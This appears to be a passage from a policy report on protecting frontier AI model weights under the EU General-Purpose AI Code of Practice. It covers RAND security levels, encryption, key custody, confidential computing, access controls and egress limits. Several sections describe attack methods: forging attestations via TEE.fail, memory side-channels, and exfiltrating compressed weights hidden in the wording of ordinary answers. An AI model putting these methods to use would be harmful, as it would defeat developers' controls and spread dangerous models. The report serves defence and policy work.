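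The higher levels cost so much because they need layers of defence that fail independently. If each layer failed one time in ten, independently of the others, two layers would fail together one time in a hundred and four layers one time in ten thousand. Layers that share an administrator or a supplier can all fail at once, so a developer has to duplicate people and equipment as well as software. Strong defences against hackers also don't make up for an unguarded building or a forgotten copy of the weights on a weaker server.

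The experts agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but they disagreed about the basics of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Developers can therefore be less confident that meeting the SL4 benchmark will stop the attackers it is designed for than they can be with SL2.

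In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible because nobody could defend a system connected to the internet against the most capable states with standard products, and some of the necessary measures might take about five years to develop. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* gives a partial design, with a plan for purpose-built SL5 facilities where trained models can answer requests. The plan divides each facility into strictly separate parts, uses devices that let data pass in only one direction, and calls for mathematical proof that key components work as specified. Operators would have to accept limited connectivity and fixed software.

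Those restrictions suit a finished model better than one in development, because researchers constantly change their code and need to inspect the results. The design covers running trained models, so a developer would still have to protect the weights during training and research, as well as its training methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposes a parallel five-level scale for protecting those methods.

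### How AI changes what weaker attackers can do

RAND based its categories on what people could do in 2024 with a given amount of labour, skill and money. AI tools make labour and skill cheaper. RAND marked seven of the 38 attack vectors as likely to change very rapidly, including deceiving staff, cracking passwords and all five AI-specific attacks. It did not mark the discovery of unknown software flaws, which is the use Anthropic feared when it restricted Mythos in April 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face in July showed that AI models can also carry out attacks themselves.

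RAND's scores give a rough idea of how much this could matter. If AI tools allowed a lone professional to match a crime group in everything except physical access and human intelligence, the number of vectors with at least a 40 percent chance of success would rise from five to 14. This is probably an overestimate, because each score in the crime-group column reflects the most capable actor in a category that includes insiders, and AI tools can't give an outsider an employee's existing access.

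AI tools can't supply some of a state's advantages, such as the power to intercept communications or protect its hackers from arrest. AI may therefore do more to raise lone professionals to roughly the level of crime groups than to raise crime groups to the level of intelligence agencies. Defenders can use the same tools to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, but this helps less against deception and bribery, which a software patch can't fix.

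A Security Goal that only names "cybercriminals" will go out of date as AI hacking tools improve. It is safer to describe what the attacker can do, for example "ten experienced professionals with $1 million and the best publicly available AI tools". The provider also needs to review this description often. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy based on the final Code, provides for an assessment at least once a year or after a material change. The release of a much better hacking model should count as a material change, since a provider that waited for its annual review could spend months relying on defences designed for less capable attackers.

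### A worked example

Suppose that in January 2027 a developer's security is at about SL2. Its current model gives little help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, but its scientists think the next one might give a lot. The developer plans to start training on 1 October 2027, finish the main run on 21 January 2028 and release the model in April.

The developer first asks who would want this ability. A terrorist group might gain more from it than a state that already employs expert biologists. RAND puts well-resourced terrorist groups in the same category as crime groups and insiders, so the developer should consider at least SL3. A state may still want the model for its other abilities, such as writing code or finding software flaws. If the developer expects a state to try to steal the model, its security goal must include defending against that state.

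The developer decides that its protections must stop crime groups and insiders before the new model could become dangerous, and must stop standard state operations before the model's successor could. RAND recommends finishing one security level before putting major effort into the next, but also starting work that takes a long time early if a company will need several levels within a few years. The developer therefore begins redesigning its data centres for SL4 immediately. Until the redesign is finished, a standard state operation would have a good chance of succeeding, so the developer must show that this risk is acceptable or hold back the model.

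The developer next needs to set a date for "before the model could become dangerous". Training the new model will use eight times as much computing as the current one did, at a steady rate over 16 weeks, so it will pass the current model's total after two weeks, on 15 October. Until then, a checkpoint is unlikely to be much more capable than a model the developer already understands. After that, nobody knows how capable a checkpoint will be. The SL3 protections must therefore be working by 15 October, although the model won't reach customers for another six months.

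| Date | What a thief could take | What should be in place |
|---|---|---|
| From January 2027 | The current model and the training code | A register of every copy; a shorter list of people with access; the start of the insider programme |
| 1 October | Very early checkpoints | Dedicated, monitored storage for the new weights; no copies on other systems |
| 15 October | Checkpoints that may soon surpass the current model | All SL3 protections, already tested by an outside team |
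| 21 January 2028 | The trained model, and test versions without refusals | The same protections for every test version |
| April | Many copies that serve customers | The same protections in every data centre that runs the model |

Measure 6.2 allows this kind of staging. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* suggested repeating the risk assessment whenever computing had grown two- to fourfold. A developer that tests on 15 October and at each doubling after that would test again on 29 October, 26 November and 21 January. Half of the training happens after the November test, so the developer might want another in December. The draft also called for extra security around versions that developers make more dangerous for testing, for instance by removing their refusals.

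The schedule leaves nine and a half months for the SL3 work. Nevo and colleagues estimated that a company could complete most of the urgent measures in about a year if it prioritised them, so the developer will probably be late. It can train in a single data centre and keep fewer checkpoints, which leaves less to protect. If that isn't enough, it should postpone the training run.

Tests may not settle whether a model is dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter "ASL-3" protections, which include security against non-state attackers, to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not determined that the model needed them, but it could not rule this out. A developer that waited for proof would leave a possibly dangerous model under weaker protections in the meantime.

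If the developer had instead chosen the April release as its deadline for SL3, the fully trained model would have had only the protections designed for its predecessor for more than two months from late January. If someone had stolen a copy in February, better security in April could not have recovered it.

Protections added late can also fail to remove an intruder. According to Nevo and colleagues, most advanced attackers, such as state groups, stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them. An attacker who stole an administrator's credentials in February might still be able to use them after the upgrade, and a copy a researcher left on an old server in March might not appear in any register. Before relying on the new system, the developer would have to search for intruders, replace passwords and encryption keys, and track down stray copies. Even a thorough search might not reveal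 whether someone had already taken the weights.

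## Protecting weights in storage, in transit and in use

The developer in the example finishes training on 21 January 2028 and saves the result as a checkpoint. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters, so the weights take up two terabytes. Over the next three months, engineers copy the file from the training cluster (the linked machines that trained the model) to long-term storage, then to a cloud company's data centre, where the model will answer customers' requests.

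The Code's protections for weights in storage, in transit and in use are in Appendices 4.1 and 4.2, which Zacherl reproduces in full. Appendix 4.1 covers the company's network in general, and Appendix 4.2 covers "unreleased model parameters". The Code doesn't define "unreleased", but the security commitment lasts until anyone can download the weights or the provider securely deletes them. So "unreleased" probably means "unpublished", and would include the weights of a model that millions of people use through an API.

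### On the training cluster

During training, the weights are held in the memory of thousands of chips. Anyone who controls those machines can copy the weights, so the first step is to keep outsiders off the network.

| Measure in Appendix 4.1 | What it stops | What it doesn't stop | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong identity checks, including multi-factor log-in and limits on shared accounts | An outsider with a stolen password | An intruder who takes over an employee's session after log-in | One account active in two places; a device that nobody recognises |
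| Email filters for suspicious attachments and links | Most mass phishing | A phone call, or a message from a colleague's hijacked account | Staff report messages that the filter let through |
| Rules on removable media | Infected drives and careless copying | Anyone willing to break the rules, unless the machine also blocks the port | Records of drives that nobody approved |
| Regular software updates | Attacks on known flaws | Attacks on flaws the software's maker hasn't found | A scan finds machines running old versions |

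Appendix 4.1 also mentions "zero trust", a design in which every system checks the identity of every user and machine, including those already inside the network. Training clusters often lack such checks, because their machines exchange data constantly and checking slows them down. An intruder who gets into one machine may then be able to reach all the others. Engineers are also tempted to delay updates until a training run ends, because installing one can mean restarting machines in the middle of a 16-week run. The developer can instead save a checkpoint, update the machines and resume, though the machines sit idle for some of that time.

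Training software often writes a checkpoint to drives inside the cluster first, because this is faster, and copies it to central storage afterwards. If nobody clears those drives, pieces of the model stay on hundreds of machines that everyone thinks are empty.

### In storage

The first measure in Appendix 4.2, the internal registry of stored weights, deals with stray copies like these. An entry might list the checkpoint's digital fingerprint (a short code computed from its contents), its location, the person responsible and a deletion date.

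The registry helps the developer keep track of its own copies, but it can't prevent copying, and a thief won't record a stolen copy. Its value depends on someone regularly comparing it with the files actually on the company's systems. A scan might find a two-terabyte file with no entry, for example. The scan has to look for more than exact matches. If an engineer stores each weight in one byte instead of two to make the model cheaper to run, the new file still contains the model but is half the size and has a different fingerprint.

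Automatic backups can preserve weights that the developer believes it has deleted. Suppose the storage system copies everything to a second site each night and keeps each copy for a year. If an engineer deletes a test version of the model and marks it as deleted in the registry, a backup could survive for up to another year, perhaps on a system with weaker access rules. RAND lists "Additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" as an attack vector. The developer may discover the backup only when somebody tests the recovery system and it restores the deleted model. As long as a backup exists, the weights have not been securely deleted, so the developer's commitment to protect them continues.

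Appendix 4.2 also requires access controls on every device that stores weights, with alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, one that the company's administrators don't control. These alerts catch a researcher who moves a checkpoint to a personal machine for convenience, but not an intruder who copies the weights to a managed server and works from there. Staff also need to see the alerts quickly. Two terabytes take about 27 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, so an alert read the next morning comes too late to stop the copying. Caps on outflow can give staff more time to respond. The worst sign of failure is an unmanaged copy that turns up with no alert in the records.

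### Encryption and custody of the keys

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. The appendix sets a standard of at least 256-bit security, so an attacker would have to try up to 2^256 (about 10^77) keys. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need around 10^51 years, so thieves try to steal the key instead.

The appendix specifies that developers should store keys on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small computer chip that holds keys and uses them without revealing them. Developers can also tie a key to the machine's start-up software, so that the chip won't unlock the key if somebody has altered that software. A thief who removes or copies the drive gets only encrypted data.

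A TPM offers much less protection against someone who controls the machine while it is running. The chip is too slow to decrypt two terabytes of weights itself, so it unlocks the key and the main processor decrypts them, keeping the key in memory. An intruder with administrator access can copy the key from memory, or wait and copy the decrypted weights.

Large operators often keep their most important keys in hardware security modules, which are bigger devices that serve many machines, or in a cloud company's key service. Neither exactly matches what the appendix describes, but Measure 6.2 lets a signatory use either one if it achieves the same objective and the signatory justifies the substitution in its Model Report. A well-run hardware security module should achieve that objective.

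A common mistake is to encrypt every checkpoint with the same key. This is convenient because any machine can open any checkpoint, but a thief who gets the key from the least important machine can read every model the company has stored. The developer may notice the problem when the key service's records show one key opening files for unrelated projects, or when forgotten programs stop working after someone replaces the key. It is safer to encrypt each checkpoint with its own key, and to encrypt those keys with a master key that never leaves protected hardware. The developer can then destroy a checkpoint by deleting its key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups.

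### On the way to the serving cluster

When a developer sends a checkpoint to a cloud company's data centre, encrypting the connection stops anyone who taps the cable from reading the weights, but it protects them only between the two ends of that connection. If the connection ends at a gateway that decrypts the data and passes it on, the weights are readable at the gateway. The developer can avoid this by encrypting the file itself before sending it and keeping it encrypted until it reaches the machine that needs it. Encrypting the file this way also protects weights transported on physical drives.

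Taken literally, "256-bit security" is also a stricter standard than a 256-bit key. Two machines on an ordinary internet connection may encrypt their data with a 256-bit key but agree on that key using a method with only about 128 bits of strength. Today's computers can't break that method, but a spy could record the traffic and decrypt it once a quantum computer can break the key agreement. A file that the developer had encrypted with a separately protected key before sending it would remain unreadable.

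Appendix 4.2 allows decryption only for legitimate use and only to non-persistent memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. This protects against someone who steals a drive or buys a discarded one, but not against an administrator who reads the memory while the model is running.

Decrypted weights can easily end up on a drive by accident. When a program crashes, the system may write the contents of the program's memory to a drive so that engineers can find the fault. Some serving software also keeps a decrypted copy on a local drive to restart faster. The developer can check for such files after deliberately crashing the program in a test. If it finds readable weights, every machine with the same settings probably has them too.

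### Guarding the building

The last measure in Appendix 4.2 is to admit only people who need to be in data centres and other sensitive workplaces, and to inspect regularly for unauthorised people and devices. Entry controls stop strangers from removing drives or attaching equipment, but a technician with a valid pass could still do either, and a component could have been tampered with before delivery. An inspector might find a missing drive, a broken seal on a server or a part that doesn't match the inventory. An unexplained restart can also be a clue, since some tampering requires switching the machine off.

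Inspections work best against devices that have to stay in place, such as one that keeps recording traffic. A device that a technician attaches one day and removes the next will be gone by the monthly inspection. Cameras and a rule against opening servers alone help cover the time between inspections.

### When a cloud company owns the hardware

Renting the machines doesn't transfer the legal duty, but it does mean that another company's staff do much of the work. A typical division looks like this:

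| Area | Cloud company | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Guards, entry controls, inspections, destruction of old drives | Contract terms, audit reports, visits if the contract allows them |
| Host machines | Firmware, and the software that divides machines among customers | Checking evidence about the machines before sending them weights |
| Accounts | Reliable tools for log-ins and permissions | Deciding who can read the storage |
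| Keys | Running the key service, if the developer uses it | Deciding who can use each key, and whether the cloud company can |
| Copies | Disclosing where its systems duplicate data | The registry, backup settings and deletion |

Problems often arise when the cloud company and the developer each assume the other has handled something. For example, the cloud company may back up storage by default unless the developer turns this off, while the developer assumes no backup exists because it never asked for one.

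Encryption can give a false sense of security. Cloud companies generally encrypt stored data automatically, with keys they manage themselves. This protects the weights if someone steals a drive, but not if an intruder takes over the developer's account, because the service decrypts the data for anyone with the right permissions. It also doesn't protect them from an employee of the cloud company who can access both the data and the keys. A developer worried about such an employee can keep the master keys on its own premises, but the weights still have to be decrypted on the cloud company's machine before the model can run.

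### How confidential computing works

Whoever controls a machine's basic software can normally read everything in its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. It uses a "trusted execution environment", a part of the hardware that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. For the serving cluster, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. The cloud company starts a virtual machine for the developer, which is a computer simulated in software on a larger one. With Intel's technology, called TDX, the processor encrypts this virtual machine's memory with keys that the cloud company's software never has. Nvidia's AI chips have a matching mode that encrypts traffic to and from the chip and blocks outside access to its memory.
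2. While the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loads. Any change to the software gives a different fingerprint.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a key that the developer can trace back to Intel, and the Nvidia chip signs a report about its own state. These signed statements are the attestation. The virtual machine sends them to a key server that the developer controls.
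4. The key server checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. Only if everything matches does it send the checkpoint's key, in a form that this virtual machine alone can open. The virtual machine then decrypts the weights inside its isolated memory.

A cloud administrator who tries to read the memory gets encrypted data. An engineer who alters the serving program to save the weights elsewhere gets no key, because the alteration changes the program's fingerprint.

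Attestation shows only which software is running, and approved software can still have a flaw that lets an attacker extract the weights. Anyone who can add to the list of approved software can also add a malicious program, so at least two people should have to agree on each entry. Requests from unknown software in the key server's records may be a sign of failure. Another may be a list of exceptions, if engineers let machines receive keys despite failing the check because a service was down and customers were waiting.

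Developers also have to take some things about the hardware on trust. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that weights stay encrypted in the chip's own memory. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, describe that memory as blocked to outsiders but not encrypted. The second account fits better with the fact that work inside the chip runs at almost full speed. The disagreement is less surprising given that Nvidia's materials document parts of the design only sparsely, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025).

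Models too large for one chip create another gap. On the Nvidia B300 system that Yin and Wang tested, the chips communicate through switches that the cloud company's software configures. The developer can check each chip's attestation, but it can't verify the software that controls the switches or the routes that software has set up, so it has to trust both. The traffic between the chips is encrypted, so this doesn't expose the weights to the cloud company.

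### What it costs in speed

Both teams measured the slowdown from confidential computing on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and their results appear to differ widely. Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, found that a well-configured system with B200 chips lost about 1 to 3 percent of its speed when answering requests. Yin and Wang, of Phala, found losses of 13 to 27 percent on B300 chips for most of the heavy workloads they tried. Both companies have an interest in confidential computing, and most of the B300 results come from single runs.

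The two papers largely agree that the delay comes from communication, above all between the main processor and the AI chip, because each message needs extra work to encrypt and check it. Calculations inside the chip are hardly slower. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, a single step of text generation required about 181 instructions to the chip. Confidential computing made the step take 2.4 times as long when the instructions were sent one at a time, but only 4 percent longer when they were bundled together.

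A developer can recover much of the performance lost to confidential computing by changing its software. Confidential computing forces data transfers to run one at a time, so Yin and Wang switched off a scheduling feature that normally saves time by overlapping them. This reduced one model's performance loss from about 21 percent to 9 percent. They also cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to about 8. For a service that needs 10,000 chips, a 3 percent loss means buying or renting roughly 300 more, while a 27 percent loss means about 3,700.

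Confidential mode slows training more. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 10 to 13 percent, which would add about two weeks to the example's 16-week run. But they trained on one server with eight chips, whereas training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips across many servers. They didn't measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently. Confidential mode also disables some of the tools engineers use to find out why a program is slow, because those tools could reveal protected data. Losing them is a bigger problem in research than in a finished service.

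### Attacks published in 2025 and 2026

TEE.fail, published in October 2025, is the most serious of these attacks for weight security. The attacker needs physical access to a server and control of its operating system. They fit a small device between a memory module and its socket and record the encrypted data passing through. Because the processors always encrypt the same data at the same location in the same way, the researchers could use the repetitions to work out secret keys. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports building the device for under $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack.

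The researchers obtained the keys used for Intel's attestations from fully updated machines. An attacker with these keys can produce a valid attestation for a computer that has no protection. The researchers also passed Nvidia's check by presenting an attestation from a different computer. A key server that relied only on attestations would send the attacker the key for the weights. The damage also extends beyond the server that the attacker opened and continues after the device is removed.

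In its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel keeps physical attacks of this type "out of scope", meaning it doesn't promise to stop them. SC Media reported that AMD takes the same position and that neither company intends to issue a fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Intel (2025) pointed out that two attacks from earlier in 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, also relied on direct access to the hardware. Those attacks worked on an older type of memory, and The Hacker News (2025) called TEE.fail the first such attack on the current type, DDR5.

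The vendors' answer is reasonable for a well-guarded data centre. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of entry control at Google's sites. But the vendors' answer also means that confidential computing can't make up for a poorly guarded building, and a bribed technician may need only a few minutes to carry out an attack. As a further defence, Chuang and colleagues suggest releasing secrets only to particular processors known to be in secure places. A developer that already keeps an inventory of its servers can do this fairly easily.

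Other attacks don't require physical access to the machine. TDXRay, from April 2026, requires only control of the cloud company's host software. By watching timing and the use of shared parts of the processor, the attacker can infer something about the data inside a confidential virtual machine. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says programmers can prevent this by following Intel's guidance, so that a program's use of memory doesn't depend on secret data, but this leaves the work to the developer. Most of a model's calculations read the weights in an order that doesn't depend on their values, so this kind of leak probably threatens keys and customers' text more than the weights themselves. However, the blog Unmitigated Risk lists a related 2024 attack, HyperTheft, in which researchers recovered weights from patterns in encrypted memory.

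*GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack by someone who can run programs on an Nvidia chip. The attacker repeatedly disturbs the chip's memory to change single bits, and gains control first of the chip and then of the main processor. The researchers used the attack to steal cryptographic keys and tamper with AI models, though they demonstrated the complete attack on only one chip. They also found a flaw in Nvidia's driver, the software that lets a computer operate the chip. A developer can reduce the risk by never letting outsiders' programs share a chip with its weights and by installing driver updates promptly.

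### What "as appropriate" requires

Appendix 4.2 qualifies two measures with the words "as appropriate": encryption in storage and transit, and confidential computing. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk, and the purpose of these measures is to stop the attackers in the Security Goal. A provider would therefore find it difficult to justify leaving out a measure because it is inconvenient.

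The glossary also makes the Security Goal more demanding than it appears from Measure 6.1 alone. Its definition of "non-state external threats" matches RAND's description of a crime group's operation almost word for word, with the budget in euros instead of dollars. Its definition of insiders includes senior managers and senior researchers. A signatory therefore has to plan for more than hobbyists and careless contractors, and the Code keeps more of the minimum from its earlier drafts than the measure shows.

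Against attackers that strong, encrypting stored weights seems necessary in nearly every case. Encryption adds little overhead, and the appendix calls for weights to be "always" encrypted before it adds the qualifier. A very early checkpoint may again be an exception. The qualifier may also be meant to allow other arrangements for the keys.

Whether signatories need confidential computing is less clear. RAND includes it only at SL4, the level for stopping most state operations, so a signatory could argue that a security goal limited to criminals and insiders doesn't require it. The AI Office could reply that a dishonest administrator is an insider, and that reading a running machine's memory is one of the easiest ways for an administrator to try to steal the weights. That reply is stronger when the machine belongs to a cloud company whose employees the developer hasn't vetted.

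If serving a model confidentially reduces a provider's capacity by only a few percent, the overhead is a poor reason not to do it. No published measurement shows the overhead of confidential training on tens of thousands of chips, so a provider has a better case for using other protections there instead, such as its own guarded building and very few administrators.

The objective behind confidential computing still applies to a provider that decides not to use it. Appendix 4.2 requires protections that prevent unauthorised access to weights "during use", and doesn't qualify that objective with "as appropriate". The provider should therefore be able to explain what else stops an administrator from copying the weights out of memory. Trust in its administrators alone doesn't meet the objective.

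### Data sets and algorithms

Recital 115 of the AI Act lists algorithms, data sets, weights and servers as things a provider could secure, but Appendix 4.2 covers only weights. The general network protections in Appendix 4.1 also cover a signatory's data sets and algorithms, and a later part of the appendix addresses tampering with training data. However, the appendix does not call for a registry of data sets or for encrypting the notes that describe a training method.

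The omission follows from Commitment 6, which is about risks to the model itself, and stealing a training method is not the same as stealing a model. Still, Measure 6.2 requires appropriate protections "including" those in Appendix 4, and under the glossary "including" introduces a minimum. If a stolen data set or method would help an attacker get at the model, or at something equally dangerous, the recital gives the AI Office a reason to ask how the provider protects it.

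Much training data is public anyway, but some data sets deserve better protection than the rest:

- Exercises and model answers that specialists wrote for the later stages of training can be expensive to replace.
- Records of customers' conversations may contain personal data, which EU law protects separately.
- A developer that removes hazardous biology papers from its training data may end up with a convenient collection of exactly those papers.

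The third kind could help an attacker who has no model. The developer should delete it or guard it as carefully as a checkpoint.

### Why know-how is harder to protect than a file

RAND's July 2026 study of "algorithmic insights" covers the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Twenty experts took part in a May 2025 workshop and rated which attackers could use which methods. The resulting list has 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as the earlier study of weights. Six are new: former employees, coaxing information out of staff in conversation, surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

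Most of these methods would be useless for stealing two terabytes of weights, because nobody can photograph a trillion numbers or repeat them in conversation. But a researcher can explain an important idea in a hundred words, which take up about 600 bytes. Even if the developer limited its network so that the weights would take a year to leak out, about 63 kilobytes could still leave every second, enough for a hundred such explanations.

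The measures in Appendix 4.2 protect secret techniques less well than weights for the same reason. A registry can list the servers that hold a checkpoint, but not the people who remember how the team fixed an unstable training run. The developer can make old copies of the weights unreadable by deleting a key, but can't erase what a departing employee knows. RAND adds that company chatbots and coding assistants with wide access to internal code may reveal a secret technique to staff who shouldn't know it.

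Unlike stolen weights, a stolen method is of little use to someone who can't train a model, but a well-equipped rival can apply it to every model it trains from then on. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that rate, a year's worth of secret improvements could cut a rival's computing bill by nearly two-thirds. Some ideas lose their value within weeks, though, because other researchers find them independently.

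RAND's main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. Its five levels, which match the five for weights, quickly become intrusive. The first adds little to ordinary good security. At the second, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. The third adds formal compartments with lists of approved members, and bans personal devices for AI research. The fourth includes shielded rooms, strict rules on foreign travel and checks on what staff publish. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, remote work on protected methods stops, and some staff might live on site.

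A company can tightly restrict access to its weights without disrupting most employees' work. The higher security levels for know-how restrict the employees themselves, which can hinder research because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. The experts mostly agreed that strong protection would be effective but costly, and disagreed about when it would be worth the cost. RAND therefore doesn't expect a company to choose the same level for its weights and its know-how, and gives the example of a company that protects its weights at the fourth level and its know-how at the second.

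## Limiting access and outflow through interfaces

Encryption and confidential computing keep the weights from people who have no reason to access them. But engineers need to update a model, researchers to study it and customers to get answers from it, so some software interfaces must be able to read the weights and send out results. Appendix 4.3 of the Code, which Zacherl reproduces, calls for "hardening" these interfaces so that each one gives its users what they need while making the weights difficult to copy.

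### Who and what can reach the weights

Under Appendix 4.3, a signatory explicitly authorises only the people and software that need access to the weights, enforces this with multi-factor log-in, and checks the permissions at least every six months. A researcher who moves to another team in January could still keep access until July, so it is safer to end permissions automatically when somebody changes roles. Software permissions need the same attention, because a script written to convert checkpoints for one project may still have permission to read every checkpoint two years later.

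The appendix also calls for a security review of any software interface that can reach the weights. Reviewers would look for problems such as a forgotten function that exports a checkpoint or an error log that records parts of the model. The signatory can have a security team do this by hand, or it can rely on automated reviews at least as strict as the strictest it uses for other sensitive code. Because the standard for automated reviews depends on the signatory's other reviews, it is weak if those are poor.

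Finally, the signatory limits how many people have "non-hardened" access, such as an administrator's log-in to a machine that holds decrypted weights, though the appendix gives no number. Most researchers can work through a hardened interface instead. They might submit a job that trains a checkpoint on a new data set and get back test scores, without being able to open the checkpoint file.

### Approval by two people

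Approval by a second person is a common way to control the direct access that remains, though Appendix 4.3 does not mention it. A researcher states which checkpoint she needs, why and for how long. A colleague approves the request, and the system issues a log-in that expires. One dishonest employee, or a thief with one stolen account, then can't get the weights alone. Two employees who work together still can, and so can one whose colleague approves requests without reading them.

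How much time researchers lose depends mostly on how often they need approval. Suppose 60 researchers each request direct access four times a week and wait half an hour each time, and each request takes an approver five minutes. The company loses 120 hours a week to waiting, the equivalent of three full-time employees, and another 20 to reviewing requests. The approvers face 48 requests a day and will probably stop reading them carefully. If hardened interfaces can handle nine-tenths of the work, the waiting falls to 12 hours a week and the approvers see about five requests a day.

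Requiring approval for access is harder in emergencies. If a training run on 20,000 chips crashes at three in the morning and each chip costs $2 an hour, waiting half an hour for an approver wastes $20,000. Companies often keep an emergency route that lets one engineer in immediately and sets off an alarm. An attacker can use that route too, so the alarm has to reach someone on duty.

These controls most hinder interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model works. Researchers record the model's internal activity. In a model with 100 layers and 16,000 numbers per layer, at two bytes each, one token produces 3.2 megabytes of recordings, so a million tokens produce 3.2 terabytes, more than the weights. The recordings can also reveal the weights, because someone who has the numbers going into and coming out of one part of the model, for enough tokens, can calculate that part's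 weights with ordinary algebra. Researchers therefore need to do their analysis inside the protected network and take out only the results.

### How long a theft would take

Appendix 4.3 gives "output rate limiting" as an example of a way to make theft through an interface harder. The phrase could mean a limit on how many requests a customer can send, which many providers have but which does nothing against an intruder who bypasses the customer interface. It could also mean an egress limit, which caps the data that can leave a protected network in a given time, whoever sends it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no attacker can have stolen more than that. An egress limit should run on a separate device, because an intruder who controls the server could switch off a limit that runs there.

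At 100 megabytes a second, the two terabytes of weights in the running example would take about 5.6 hours to leave:

2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 100 = 20,000 seconds.

At one megabyte a second, they would take 23 days, which gives the security team a reasonable chance to notice.

A thief can shorten the time needed to copy out the weights by compressing them first. Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but their compressed models have to work immediately and quickly. A thief can compress further, accepting a damaged copy and repairing it later. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that replaces groups of weights with the closest match from a short list of typical groups, then repairs the model by training it further. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this reduced the size from the usual 16 bits per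 parameter to 1.15. After repair, the model scored 54.9 percent on a general knowledge test, against 56.5 percent for the original. The repair took about 0.01 percent as much data as the original training.

The researchers say models can be made 16 to 100 times smaller "with minimal trade-offs", but their tests of working models do not fully support this. A seven-billion-parameter model fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at about 1.5 bits per parameter, though it received much less repair training. The highest figures come from a 70-billion-parameter model, for which they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not whether the model still worked. Still, larger models seemed easier to compress by that measure, and defenders should expect thieves to get better at this. Sixteenfold compression would cut the 23 days to about 35 hours, and hundredfold compression to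 under six hours.

### Why each channel needs its own limit

A developer can't set one low limit on outgoing data for the whole service, because customers' answers have to leave too. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive about ten pages of text. That is 30 kilobytes per user and three terabytes a day in total, compared with two terabytes for the weights. A limit high enough to let this text through, about 35 megabytes a second on average, would also let the weights out in 16 hours.

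The developer can do much better by limiting each channel separately. The table assumes that 1,000 groups of machines share customer requests equally and an account may receive up to ten times the average amount of text.

| Channel | Assumed limit | Full weights (2 TB) | 16 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All text answers together | 35 MB a second | 16 hours | 1 hour | 10 minutes |
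| One group of serving machines | 35 kB a second | 22 months | 6 weeks | 1 week |
| Logs and monitoring data | 10 kB a second | 6 years | 5 months | 3 weeks |
| One customer account | 300 kB a day | 18,000 years | 1,100 years | 180 years |

These times apply only if the thief fills the channel completely, which would cut off its normal users and attract attention, so a careful thief would go more slowly. But a thief who controls many groups of machines can use all their channels at once, so the developer also needs to prevent intruders from moving between groups.

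Speech and video need much higher data limits than text. Half an hour of speech takes up about a thousand times as much data as ten pages of text, and video takes up far more. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from the software that produces images and sound. The machines holding the valuable weights then send out only text, and only the other machines use the high-capacity connection.

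Text also compresses better than weights, so a developer can compress customers' answers before they reach the limit. If this shrinks the text to a quarter of its size, the developer can cut the limit to a quarter as well, which quadruples each time in the first row. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* describes a stricter arrangement in which the most capable model only answers short questions from a weaker one, and the weaker model writes the full reply.

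A patient thief can hide the weights in ordinary answers. Brown and colleagues model an intruder who already controls the servers and slips data into the text that fake customers receive, for example through small choices of wording. The time in days is

*T* = (*M* × *c*) ÷ (*E* × *N* × *s*),

where *M* is the size of the model, *c* the fraction left after compression, *E* the daily output per user, *N* the number of fake users and *s* the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. They assume a 1.8-trillion-parameter model, 200,000 fake users and a share of one-tenth. With text alone, the theft takes 6,000 days uncompressed and about 188 days at 32-fold compression. If each user also receives one image a day, these fall to 118 days and less than four.

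Compression matters so much because a shorter theft gives the developer fewer chances to notice it. With a 0.1 percent chance of detection each day, the 6,000-day theft almost always fails, while the 188-day one succeeds 83 percent of the time. These results depend heavily on the assumed chance of detection. At 1 percent a day, the 188-day theft succeeds only about 15 percent of the time. The developer gains from monitoring as well as from a tighter limit, and serving machines are fairly easy to monitor because they do one predictable job.

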